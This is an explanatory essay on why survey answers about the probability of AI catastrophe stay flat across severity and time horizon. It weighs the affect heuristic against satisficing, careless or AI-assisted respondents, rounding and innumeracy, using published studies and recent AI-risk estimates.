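# Why survey probabilities stay flat without emotion: low effort, innumeracy, rounding, fifty-fifty answers and misread questions

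## Flat probability answers and the inference to worry

Researchers who survey opinion about artificial intelligence often ask for the probability, in per cent, that AI will cause a catastrophe. The answer ought to depend on severity (how bad the outcome has to be to count) and on the time horizon (the period within which it has to happen). Suppose a respondent puts the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity in the next ten years at 10 per cent. The respondent gives the same answer when asked about the death of every human being in those ten years, and still says 10 per cent, or perhaps 12, when the interviewer extends the period to a hundred years.

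Flat answers are stated probabilities that change little or not at all when the severity or the time period in the question changes. They look odd because one outcome or period includes the other. The death of everyone is one of the ways in which at least a tenth can die, so it cannot be more probable and will normally be less probable. A hundred years include the first ten, so the longer period should normally get the higher figure. Some readers of such surveys conclude that a respondent who answered "10 per cent" was reporting worry rather than estimating a likelihood. This inference is the affective reading, named after affect, the psychologists' word for a quick feeling of good or bad that can influence a judgment.

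### The argument of September 2026

The respondent above is invented, but a real estimate of the same size made the news in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, warning that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) puts human lives at risk. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger also called current risks low and said the figure applied to a future without proper safeguards. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that prominent researchers backed the warning, though one of them, Paul Christiano, described a risk of irreversible loss of control rather than extinction.

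Shendruk (2026) made the sharpest complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation records, but no such record exists for extinction by AI. Nobody has measured or calculated anything, so the public ends up trusting the speaker's reputation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had offered 10 to 20 per cent himself, conceded much of this. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him telling CNN that people who give such probabilities are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling".

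Some probabilities also stayed the same in retelling while the questions attached to them changed. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" exactly, but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10 per cent chance "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Shendruk's table lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25 per cent for human extinction. Scribner gives the same range for "a catastrophic outcome" and points out that people who talk of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. This flatness comes from the retelling and is not evidence of how Hubinger or Amodei think, since judging whether a person's answers are flat requires their answers to at least two questions.

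A lack of data behind survey answers also doesn't show that they express worry. A detective's hunch about who committed a crime may have almost no evidence behind it and still be a belief. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that most people who answer such surveys do a careful risk analysis. He was discussing a poll in which half of the AI researchers gave a probability of 5 per cent or more to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. But people skip careful analysis out of boredom as well as fear, so skipping it doesn't show that they are worried. Flatness matters because arguing that a number expresses a feeling requires knowing what changes the number and what doesn't.

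### Flat people and flat medians

Survey reports usually give a mean or a median rather than each person's answers. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Most reports on AI risk favour the median because a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot. But the median also has a weakness here, which an example with five invented respondents can show.

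| Respondent | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity (%) | AI kills everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 8 |
| E | 60 | 30 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 17.6 | 8.7 |

Four of the five gave a lower figure for the worse outcome, one of them by a factor of ten, but the median did not move. The median can also move when most answers stay the same. If five people first say 2, 5, 10, 10 and 20 per cent, and one of those who said 10 then says 4 to the second question, the median drops from 10 to 5 even though the other four repeat their answers. So a report that "the median was 5 per cent for both outcomes" does not show whether any respondent gave a flat answer. The affective reading is a claim about what happens in a person's mind, and flat medians are weak support for it.

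How the researcher asks the questions matters as much. In a within-person comparison, each person answers several versions of a question. In a between-group comparison, different people answer each version, ideally assigned at random, and the researcher compares the groups. Only the within-person comparison can show that an individual's answers stay flat. But it also lets respondents see that the question has changed from a tenth of humanity to all of it, and they may adjust the number for that reason or copy their last answer.

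When separate groups each see only one number, they have nothing to compare it with, and this alone can produce flat answers. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee on the price of second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered far more for the bigger one. When separate groups each saw a single dictionary, the smaller one got the higher offers, because hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Slovic found a similar effect with numbers of lives. People gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives (13.6 on a scale from 0 to 20) than a separate group gave to one that would save 150 lives (10.4). A survey respondent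 who sees only the words "a tenth of humanity" may find that number just as hard to judge.

### How a feeling could flatten a probability

The affect account starts with a shortcut that Slovic and colleagues call the affect heuristic. They argue that people carry images of things in memory, each tagged with a good or bad feeling, and consult the tags when a judgment is hard. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) adds that feelings about a risk can differ from a considered evaluation of it, because the evaluation takes in probability and severity, while the feeling depends heavily on how vividly a person can picture the outcome. That picture doesn't include the probability. The image of winning the state lottery is about the same whether the chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000.

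In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, volunteers were told the probability of a painful electric shock and then waited through a countdown to it, while the experimenters measured their anxiety by heart rate and skin conductance. Bigger shocks produced more arousal, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that fear may depend more on whether a bad outcome is possible than on how probable it is. They also cite an investment study by Weber and Hsee, in which the prices people would pay for risky options varied with the probabilities, while their reported worry varied much less. The statistical support for that contrast is modest, since only one of the two effects reached the usual threshold for significance and neither was far from it.

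The best-known test is by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They started from prospect theory's weighting function, a curve that converts a stated probability into the weight it has in a person's choice. The curve rises steeply just above zero, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again just below certainty. They predicted that this shape would be more extreme for outcomes that arouse strong feeling, with a big jump from impossible to barely possible and then very little change until near-certainty.

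In the shock experiment, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe from a 1999 version of the work, people named the most they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, they offered $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, they offered $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent. The 99-fold rise in probability therefore raised their offers 18-fold for the monetary loss, but by less than half for the shock.

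The other experiment asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the group that imagined having only a 1 per cent chance of getting what they chose, 70 per cent preferred the kiss, compared with 35 per cent in the group for whom the outcome was certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and did not reproduce the result: 47 per cent chose the kiss at low probability and 51 per cent under certainty, a small difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment, so it neither confirms nor refutes those figures.

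Where such results do hold, their meaning is also disputed. *Valuing Money and Things* attributes the pattern to a difference between money and everything else. A person can multiply $20 by a probability, at least roughly, but nobody can do the same with an electric shock. This explains insensitivity to probability without emotion, and the explanation would apply to human extinction as readily as to electric shocks.

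Later work has strengthened the finding without settling that dispute. In the first study of *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), 40 students said what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as memory loss or insomnia. The same students then chose between drugs that carried a stated chance of a side effect, and between matching lotteries that replaced each side effect with the price they had given for it. They reversed their choice between the two versions 46 per cent of the time. A further experiment recorded what people looked at before choosing, and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when side effects were at stake. But like the earlier work, the paper compares money with something that is not money, so it does not rule out the rival explanation.

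In all of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the probability and measured how much it affected a price, a choice or heart rate. In a survey on AI risk, respondents have to supply the probability themselves. To explain survey answers, the affect account therefore needs a further step, in which respondents consult a feeling and turn its strength into a percentage.

The closest evidence for that step in the review by Slovic and colleagues comes from British toxicologists. They quickly rated 30 chemical items from bad to good, then judged the risk from a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Even at these doses, 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge a chemical riskier the worse they had rated it. The median correlation was −0.50, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. This is impressive, though a toxicologist's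 quick "bad" rating for dioxin presumably reflects a good deal of toxicology as well as feeling. The account also rests on the finding that people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has little benefit, as if one overall feeling lay behind both judgments. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication in two studies, found this link again across three technologies, so it has held up better than the kiss finding.

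Suppose the extra step is sound. A respondent pictures machines killing people, feels dread and bases a number on that dread. The picture is the same for ten years as for a hundred, so the number is too. The prediction for severity is less simple. Bigger shocks did cause more arousal, and if dread works that way, the death of everyone should get a higher figure than the death of a tenth, which would be incoherent but not flat. The answers would be flat only if dread had already reached its ceiling, which is plausible at this scale. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) argue in *Music, pandas, and muggers* that people who value things by feeling are relatively insensitive to amounts, and Slovic and colleagues describe a numbing to large death tolls, in which the gap between no deaths and one feels larger than the gap between 570 and 670. The prediction for time horizon is also complicated, since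 Loewenstein and colleagues list the immediacy of a risk among the things that stir feeling. A catastrophe within ten years might frighten people more than one within a hundred, and so raise the number for the shorter horizon.

### From flatness to worry in four steps

Written out as an argument, the affective reading runs:

1. An answer that rested on a belief about likelihood would vary with severity and time horizon.
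2. These answers do not vary with them.
3. Affect explains this better than anything else does.
4. So the answers express affect.

Step 1 can fail because equal answers are sometimes coherent. Someone who thinks that any AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill the rest should give both outcomes the same probability. Someone who expects the catastrophe within ten years or never has no reason to give a higher probability for a hundred years.

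Step 2 is a factual claim about particular surveys, and two equal medians do not establish it. Step 4 needs careful wording. If Slovic and colleagues are right, people use feeling as a cue to how likely something is, much as they use the ease of remembering examples. A respondent who does this may sincerely believe the 10 per cent but has not considered it carefully. The psychology could at most support saying that the answer "reports worry and not a considered belief".

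The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that affect is the best explanation. Flat answers favour worry over a rival explanation only to the extent that worry would produce them more often. The odds after seeing the answers are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. If 80 in 100 worried respondents would give flat answers and only 40 in 100 unworried but hurried ones would, a flat answer doubles the odds of worry against hurry. If the rate is 80 in 100 for both, the odds do not change.

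Flat answers can also have causes other than dread. A respondent may write the same number twice to get through the questionnaire, or may not understand the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Rounding can turn both 8 and 11 into 10. "Fifty per cent" can mean "I don't know", and people who are unsure of their answer tend to give a middle value whatever the question. Some respondents don't notice that the question has changed. Any of these can occur alongside dread, and haste may well make people rely on dread more, but each can flatten answers without it.

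## Satisficing and low respondent effort

Someone who writes the same number twice to get to the end of a questionnaire is satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on without fully reading, recalling and judging. The term comes from Herbert Simon, and Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies surveys, applied it to questionnaires in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). On Krosnick's theory, respondents can give bad answers without any emotion being involved, just because a question takes more work than they are willing to do.

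### Four steps, rushed or skipped

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes four steps in answering a question well. The respondent has to interpret the question and work out what the researcher wants to know, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a single judgment, and turn that judgment into one of the answers offered. If a survey asks for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within ten years, a careful respondent would have to notice both "a tenth" and "ten years", recall what they know about AI and past disasters, weigh it up, and convert a judgment like "unlikely but not crazy" into a percentage.

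In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly. They skim the question, stop searching their memory early and pick an answer that is roughly right. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment. They glance at the question and choose an answer that will look reasonable to the researcher, taking a hint from the wording if they find one and answering arbitrarily otherwise. Krosnick treats the difference as one of degree, on a scale from full effort to strong satisficing.

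Both weak and strong satisficing can produce flat answers. A weak satisficer may skim past "a tenth" and answer a vaguer question about AI going badly wrong, so the wording that differs between versions doesn't affect the judgment. A strong satisficer answers without forming a judgment, so the wording has no effect there either. Answers can stay flat for these reasons even in a between-group comparison, where respondents have no earlier answer to copy.

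### Why a catastrophe question invites low effort

According to Krosnick's theory, respondents are more likely to satisfice when the task is hard, when they have less ability and when they have less motivation. All three conditions apply to a question about AI catastrophe.

The task is hard because respondents have no earlier case of human extinction to recall. Even clever people can have low ability in Krosnick's sense, which includes practice at thinking about the topic and having a ready-made judgment on it. Very few members of the public can have worked out a probability of human extinction before being surveyed.

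Respondents have little motivation partly because nobody will ever check their answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews ways of getting honest answers to questions that the researcher can't verify. If thinking takes any effort, and careful and careless answers earn the same reward, then a respondent who cares only about the reward has no reason to think. Promising to pay for accuracy later doesn't help when the question is about extinction. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who estimates the chance that their firm will go bankrupt and can collect a reward only if it survives. The employee does best by answering zero, whatever the real risk, and so would anyone whose payment depended on humanity surviving.

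Lehmann also describes an experiment that avoided the problem. Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people from the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to different rewards. Some were asked only for their forecasts. Others were paid more the better they predicted what a group of proven forecasters had said, and the participants paid this way gave significantly more accurate answers. Atanasov and colleagues found that a similar reward improved judgments of low-probability events. Lehmann nevertheless calls the evidence for such schemes limited and generally weak. It is also unclear whether extra effort explains the improvement, because asking oneself what an expert would say may itself lead to better answers.

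People answer surveys for reasons other than money, and Krosnick mentions intellectual challenge, altruism and the wish to help governments make better decisions. People who dread AI seem to have more reason than most to take the question seriously. If so, low effort should be rarer among them, and the flat answers it causes should come mainly from people who don't much care. This is close to the opposite of the affective reading.

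The evidence for that last step is poor, however. Krosnick reviews two habits that satisficing seems to explain: agreeing with whatever the question states, and choosing an option because of its place in the list. Both are more common among people with limited cognitive skills, on difficult questions and when respondents are tired. But neither is more common among people who find the topic less important or have weaker feelings about it. Ability, difficulty and fatigue therefore have decent support as causes of satisficing, but low personal concern does not, so we can't assume that worried respondents answer more carefully.

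### Copying the last answer

Straightlining is giving the same answer to every item in a set. Krosnick calls it nondifferentiation and gives the example of a survey that asks how important equality, freedom and happiness are. A respondent who wants to finish can say all of them are very important. Straightlining is more common among less educated respondents and towards the end of a questionnaire, and is especially pronounced among people with low verbal ability.

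This evidence comes from rating scales, but people answering probability questions face much the same temptation. When a grid has boxes for the chance of catastrophe within ten, fifty and a hundred years, the quickest way to fill them is to type the same number three times. This also makes the answers correlate, so a researcher who checks only for consistency may mistake the copied answers for a stable opinion.

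A respondent may think hard about the first question, answer 10 per cent, and then repeat that number for longer horizons because the thinking was tiring. The later answers are then worthless as evidence about those horizons, but the first may still be a considered belief. We would wrongly discard the first answer too if we accepted the affective reading.

Researchers can check whether people copy their first answer by changing the order of the questions. If people copy, their later answers should stay close to the first, so those asked first about a hundred years should give higher figures throughout than those asked first about ten. The order should matter less if every answer comes from the same feeling of dread. Researchers can also ask which is more likely, the death of at least a tenth of humanity or the death of everyone. Krosnick reports that rankings, which force people to put items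 in order, generally give better data than ratings, and that the two became equally valid once researchers removed the straightliners, who give every item the same rating.

When respondents broadly agree, copying keeps the median the same across horizons only if it is very common. Suppose everyone believes the chance is 1 per cent for the short horizon and 10 per cent for the long one, but 30 per cent of people copy their first answer. The mean for the long horizon falls from 10 to 7.3 per cent, while the median stays at 10. The median would drop to 1 only if more than half the sample copied.

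### What random answers do to a mean

Careless people can also make a survey look flat without giving flat answers themselves. Suppose that everyone who answers carefully believes the chance of one outcome is 1 per cent and of another 10 per cent. Now let 15 per cent of the sample answer at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. Their answers will average 50 for both questions. If *c* is the careless share and *b* the careful belief, then

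mean = (1 − *c*) × *b* + *c* × 50

The mean is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.35 per cent for the first outcome and 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 16 per cent for the second, so a tenfold difference in belief produces less than a twofold difference in the means.

| Share answering at random | Mean if careful people believe 0.1% | Mean if they believe 1% | Mean if they believe 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
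| 5% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 15% | 7.6 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 30% | 15.1 | 15.7 | 22 |

Random answers distort the mean most when probabilities are small. If 15 per cent of respondents answer at random, beliefs of 0.1 and 1 per cent both produce a mean of 8 per cent after rounding, and nearly all of that 8 comes from the random answers. Differences in percentage points shrink much less. The gap between beliefs of 1 and 10 per cent falls only from 9 points to 7.65. So whether the means look flat depends partly on whether the reader compares their ratio or their difference.

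Careless answers have little effect on medians. If all the careful respondents answer exactly 1 and 10, the medians stay at 1 and 10 unless random answers make up more than half the sample. In practice, careful answers vary, and the careless ones push the median up slightly, to between the 57th and 59th percentile of the careful answers. With a moderate spread, the medians might rise from 1 to 1.2 and from 10 to 12, which is still a tenfold difference.

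The example assumes that careless people use the whole scale evenly, but they may not. Krosnick lists "safe" choices, such as the midpoint of a scale, among the ways to satisfice. If the careless 15 per cent all wrote 50, the means would be the same as in the example. If they preferred 5 or 10 because those sound sensible, they would pull the means towards those values. Jokers could also raise the means. If 4 per cent of a sample type 100 whatever the question, they add about 4 points to the mean for every small probability.

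### The people who drank bleach

The clearest demonstration that such respondents can make a rare behaviour look common is an online survey published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, 4 per cent of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent infection. The same share reported doing so with soapy water, and the same share with household cleaner. Taken at face value, these figures meant that millions of Americans had drunk or gargled cleaning products.

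Litman, Rosen and colleagues reran the survey in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (2023), using the same wording and sample provider, with 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in July. They added questions to catch respondents who weren't reading or who say yes to everything. Respondents had to pick the word most closely related to another word, and say whether they had ever suffered a fatal heart attack, whether they knew the meaning of the made-up word "wuttlet" and, in the July sample, whether they ate concrete for its iron content.

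The raw results matched the CDC's, with 4 per cent reporting each of the three practices. But 5.8 per cent of the June sample also reported a fatal heart attack, and 11.9 per cent said they knew the meaning of the made-up word "wuttlet". Litman and colleagues classed anyone who failed a check as a problematic respondent, which covered 23 per cent of the June sample and 33 per cent of the July one. In June, 37.9 per cent of the problematic respondents said they had swallowed or gargled at least one of the cleaning products, compared with 1.3 per cent of everyone else. Problematic respondents therefore made about nine in ten of the June reports, though they were under a quarter of the sample.

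In July the figures were 24.2 per cent and zero. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because in that sample Litman and colleagues also asked people to confirm their answers and moved those who didn't into the problematic group. The follow-up answers are still convincing. Of the twelve people who had passed the first checks and reported swallowing a cleaning product, only three confirmed that they had meant to say so, and two of those said they had swallowed it by accident. The third described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih" and claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds.

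As in the arithmetic above, the errors overstated rare behaviors and understated common ones, as one would expect when some answers have no connection with the question. Problematic respondents were two to four times as likely as others to report using household cleaner on their skin, a fairly common practice, but in June they were 29 times as likely to report swallowing it. They were also less likely than others to report an increase in ordinary house cleaning.

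Older surveys had the same problem. Litman and colleagues cite 1970s research in which 4 per cent of respondents said they had used a drug the researchers had made up. In a large American study of adolescents, 253 respondents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who visited them could confirm only two cases.

These are all yes-or-no questions about things people did, whereas a survey on AI risk asks for a number. Some of the inflation came from people who say yes to everything, which they can't do when asked for a percentage. Random answers would still add noise, and the amount depends heavily on where the researcher finds respondents. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* expects 5 to 10 per cent of online data to be junk. Litman and colleagues cite estimates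 from 4 to 50 per cent, and note that several teams reported unusually bad data in the spring of 2020 from the platform they and the CDC had used. Their own figures of 23 and 33 per cent are probably towards the high end of what a researcher would normally get.

### Answers written by AI

Respondents can now also avoid effort by having a chatbot answer for them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build a program that completes surveys on its own. The program starts with an invented age, income, education and home state, records its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so the kind of question that exposed the respondents who reported drinking bleach would not reliably detect it.

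A program like this could ruin a survey without making its probabilities flat. Westwood's invented respondents gave consistent answers. The rent they reported rose with their income, and the hours they spent at children's sports events fell to zero once their children would have grown up. A program this consistent would presumably give a lower probability for the death of everyone than for the death of a tenth of people.

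People who paste in a chatbot's text but click the other answers themselves are a likelier source of flatness. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what they copied and pasted. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8 per cent of respondents on Prolific of using AI, and 83.7 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site where people do small tasks for pay. Only 67.4 per cent of the suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9 per cent of the rest, even though the leading chatbots all passed it when Xu and Malkin tried them. Xu and Malkin guess that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much attention. If so, a written answer may look thoughtful while the percentage next to it is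 close to random.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45 per cent of submissions to its authors' own studies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study with lower figures. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure, so the lead author, Andrew Gordon, suspects that the flagged answers came from older scripts that fill in forms. But Gordon works for Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents and paid for the study. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't let them examine its detector.

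Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood and others lump together people who get help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and programs that operate unaided inside a survey company's panel. Their objection is fair, though Gordon is one of the five authors and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. Evidence that a program can pass a survey's checks doesn't show that many such programs are taking surveys. But a low count is reliable only if the detector is. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against programs that imitate a whole respondent, although the programs' behaviour still left traces.

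For a survey that asks only for probabilities, the low estimates of chatbot use seem more accurate, since typing "10" is quicker than asking a chatbot what to type. If 1 per cent of answers were random and the rest were a careful 1 per cent, the mean answer would be about 1.5 per cent. With 16 per cent random answers, the figure for Mechanical Turk, the mean would be almost 9 per cent.

### Checking for low effort

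If low effort makes answers flat, the people who give flat answers should be the ones who rush, fail attention checks and give worse answers as the questionnaire goes on. Their answers should also be flat on subjects that nobody dreads.

Speed is the weakest of these signs. Some people answer quickly because they already have an opinion, and time pressure may make people rely more on feeling, so a fast answer could come from worry or boredom. Slow answers don't prove that people took care, either. Xu and Malkin expected suspected AI users to finish sooner, but this group took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

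Failed checks are more useful, because a researcher can remove the people who failed and re-examine the remaining answers. If those answers vary with severity and time horizon, carelessness was hiding the difference. If they are still flat, something other than carelessness is keeping them flat. This test depends on checks that reliably catch careless respondents, and since Westwood's experiment, researchers can no longer assume that a pass means a human was answering.

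The most direct way to separate low effort from worry would be to ask about a dull topic as well as AI catastrophe. A survey could ask for the chance that Finnish loses one of its grammatical cases within 50 years, and then within 500. Hardly anyone has thought about this question or would find it frightening, and no one will grade the answer. Low effort could explain why some respondents give the same probability for both periods on each topic, without any appeal to dread, but it would have trouble explaining why others do so only for AI.

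The dull question has to be hard. *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response*, a 2014 conference presentation on surveys of about 5,000 people, found that satisficers' opinions differed from other people's on hard issues but not on easy ones. If the dull question were easy, such as comparing the chance of rain tomorrow with the chance of rain this month, people who gave flat answers about AI might answer it sensibly. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the answers about AI were flat because AI is frightening.

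Low effort explains flat means well in cheap online samples, especially those with little screening, but much less well in panels of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 specialists in AI, economics and policy, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons averaging 92 words. Some of them no doubt got tired and copied a number, but people who only wanted to finish would not write reasons that long.

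Murphy and colleagues also checked whether low effort or poor understanding might explain why the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. The comparison looked at how high the forecasts were, not how flat they were, and the bad forecasters may have been trying hard. Still, it suggests that carelessness does not always explain the difference between public and expert surveys.

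A small careless minority also cannot produce a flat median when most careful respondents hold clearly different beliefs about the two questions. If the median stays the same among people who passed the checks and explained their reasoning, the cause must be how careful people arrive at a number. For example, someone can spend most of an hour on a survey and still not grasp how different 1 in 100 is from 1 in 10,000.

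## Innumeracy with small probabilities and with risk that builds up over time

A chance of 1 in 100 is a hundred times as large as a chance of 1 in 10,000, but many people think of both as just "unlikely". Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and small chances. Respondents who lack it can think hard about AI and still give the same probability for the death of a tenth of humanity as for the death of everyone, because they can't put the difference into numbers. They can also give the same answer for ten years as for a hundred, because they don't see how much a small yearly risk adds up over time.

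### What numeracy tests measure

*General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples* (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001) introduced one of the most widely used numeracy tests. In one of its eleven questions, people have to convert a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car in a sweepstake into the percentage of tickets that win, which is 0.1 per cent. In a much easier one, they pick the biggest risk of getting a disease from 1, 10 and 5 per cent. Even highly educated people had trouble with questions this simple.

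The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely, Galesic and colleagues presented in *Measuring Risk Literacy* (2012), is shorter and harder, so it better distinguishes levels of numeracy among educated people. One question asks how many times, on average, a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws. Three of the five sides are odd, so the answer is 30.

In both tests, people work with numbers the question supplies. A survey on AI risk supplies none, so someone could get full marks on either test and still have no idea whether the chance of extinction is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The sweepstake question comes closest to what the survey requires. A respondent who thinks "about one in a thousand" has to type 0.1, and one who can't do the conversion may type 1, which is ten times too high. If the same respondent thinks "about one in a hundred" for a milder disaster, they will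 type 1 again, this time correctly, and the answers will look flat.

### The bottom of a 0 to 100 scale

Percentage scales leave little room for small chances. If a survey accepts only whole numbers, the only answer below 1 per cent is zero. On a slider 10 centimetres long, 1 per cent is a millimetre from the end and 0.1 per cent is a tenth of a millimetre from it, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Someone who believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tenth of humanity will die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone will die has no practical way to report that hundredfold difference.

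Survey instructions often don't help with small probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked for a number between 0 and 100 per cent. It explained that 0 means the event will certainly never happen, but described everything between 0 and 50 only as more likely not to happen than to happen. A respondent who thinks the chance is one in a million can't honestly answer 0. If they answer 1 instead, they overstate their belief by a factor of 10,000.

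Mistakes near the bottom of the scale are also mostly overestimates. Someone who believes a probability is 0.1 per cent can understate it by at most 0.1 percentage points, but can overstate it by almost 100. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes earlier work by Baron and colleagues, who called this an end-of-scale effect and attributed part of the overestimation of low probabilities to it. When answers are averaged, these overestimates hide small differences much as random answers do.

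Outside surveys, people often ignore small chances. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites laboratory experiments in which many people offered nothing for insurance or a warranty, apparently because the loss seemed too unlikely to worry about. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people who normally treat a tiny probability as zero will overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it. Surveys ask people to do this. Some respondents will presumably write 0 for every version of an extinction question and others will write 1, and neither answer would change if the respondent believed the probability was ten times smaller.

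This explains why some respondents answer 0 or 1 per cent both times, but not why others answer 10 per cent both times. A respondent who gives 10 per cent for the death of a tenth of humanity could still choose from plenty of smaller whole numbers for the death of everyone. To explain why they answer 10 again, we have to suppose that they have little sense of how big 10 per cent is.

Some such people are very able. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Karger said that a journalist once asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she was an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether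 that meant zero, she replied that it was not zero, maybe 15 per cent.

For an optimist, 15 per cent is a surprisingly high number, since it means more than one chance in seven that everyone dies. A reader who saw only the number might well take it as a sign of dread, but Khan offered it as reassurance. If "15 per cent" means something like "small, but I can't rule it out", there is no reason for it to change when the period or the death toll does, because those words fit every version of the question.

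### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute showed by experiment how loosely such numbers reflect people's beliefs. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) spent months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. For comparison, it asked 912 college graduates the same extinction questions. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the superforecasters and 6 per cent for the experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2 per cent.

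The institute then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of ten chances for comparison. The list included a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, about a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning in their lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

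| | Human extinction by 2100 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, no examples | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) | 2.5 |
| "1 in X", ten examples | 1 in 15 million (0.0000067%) | 1 in 30 million (0.0000033%) | 2 |
| Size of the fall | 750,000-fold | 600,000-fold | |

Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), but the ratio between them hardly changed. The median probability of extinction from any cause was two and a half times that of extinction caused by AI in the first survey, and twice as high in the second.

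One interpretation is that people have a fairly stable idea of how risks compare but almost no idea of their absolute size. On this view, they know that AI is only one of several possible causes of extinction and that it accounts for a good part of the risk, but they take the overall level from cues in the survey. Being asked for a percentage brings to mind numbers like 5, while examples about lightning and presidents bring to mind odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions.

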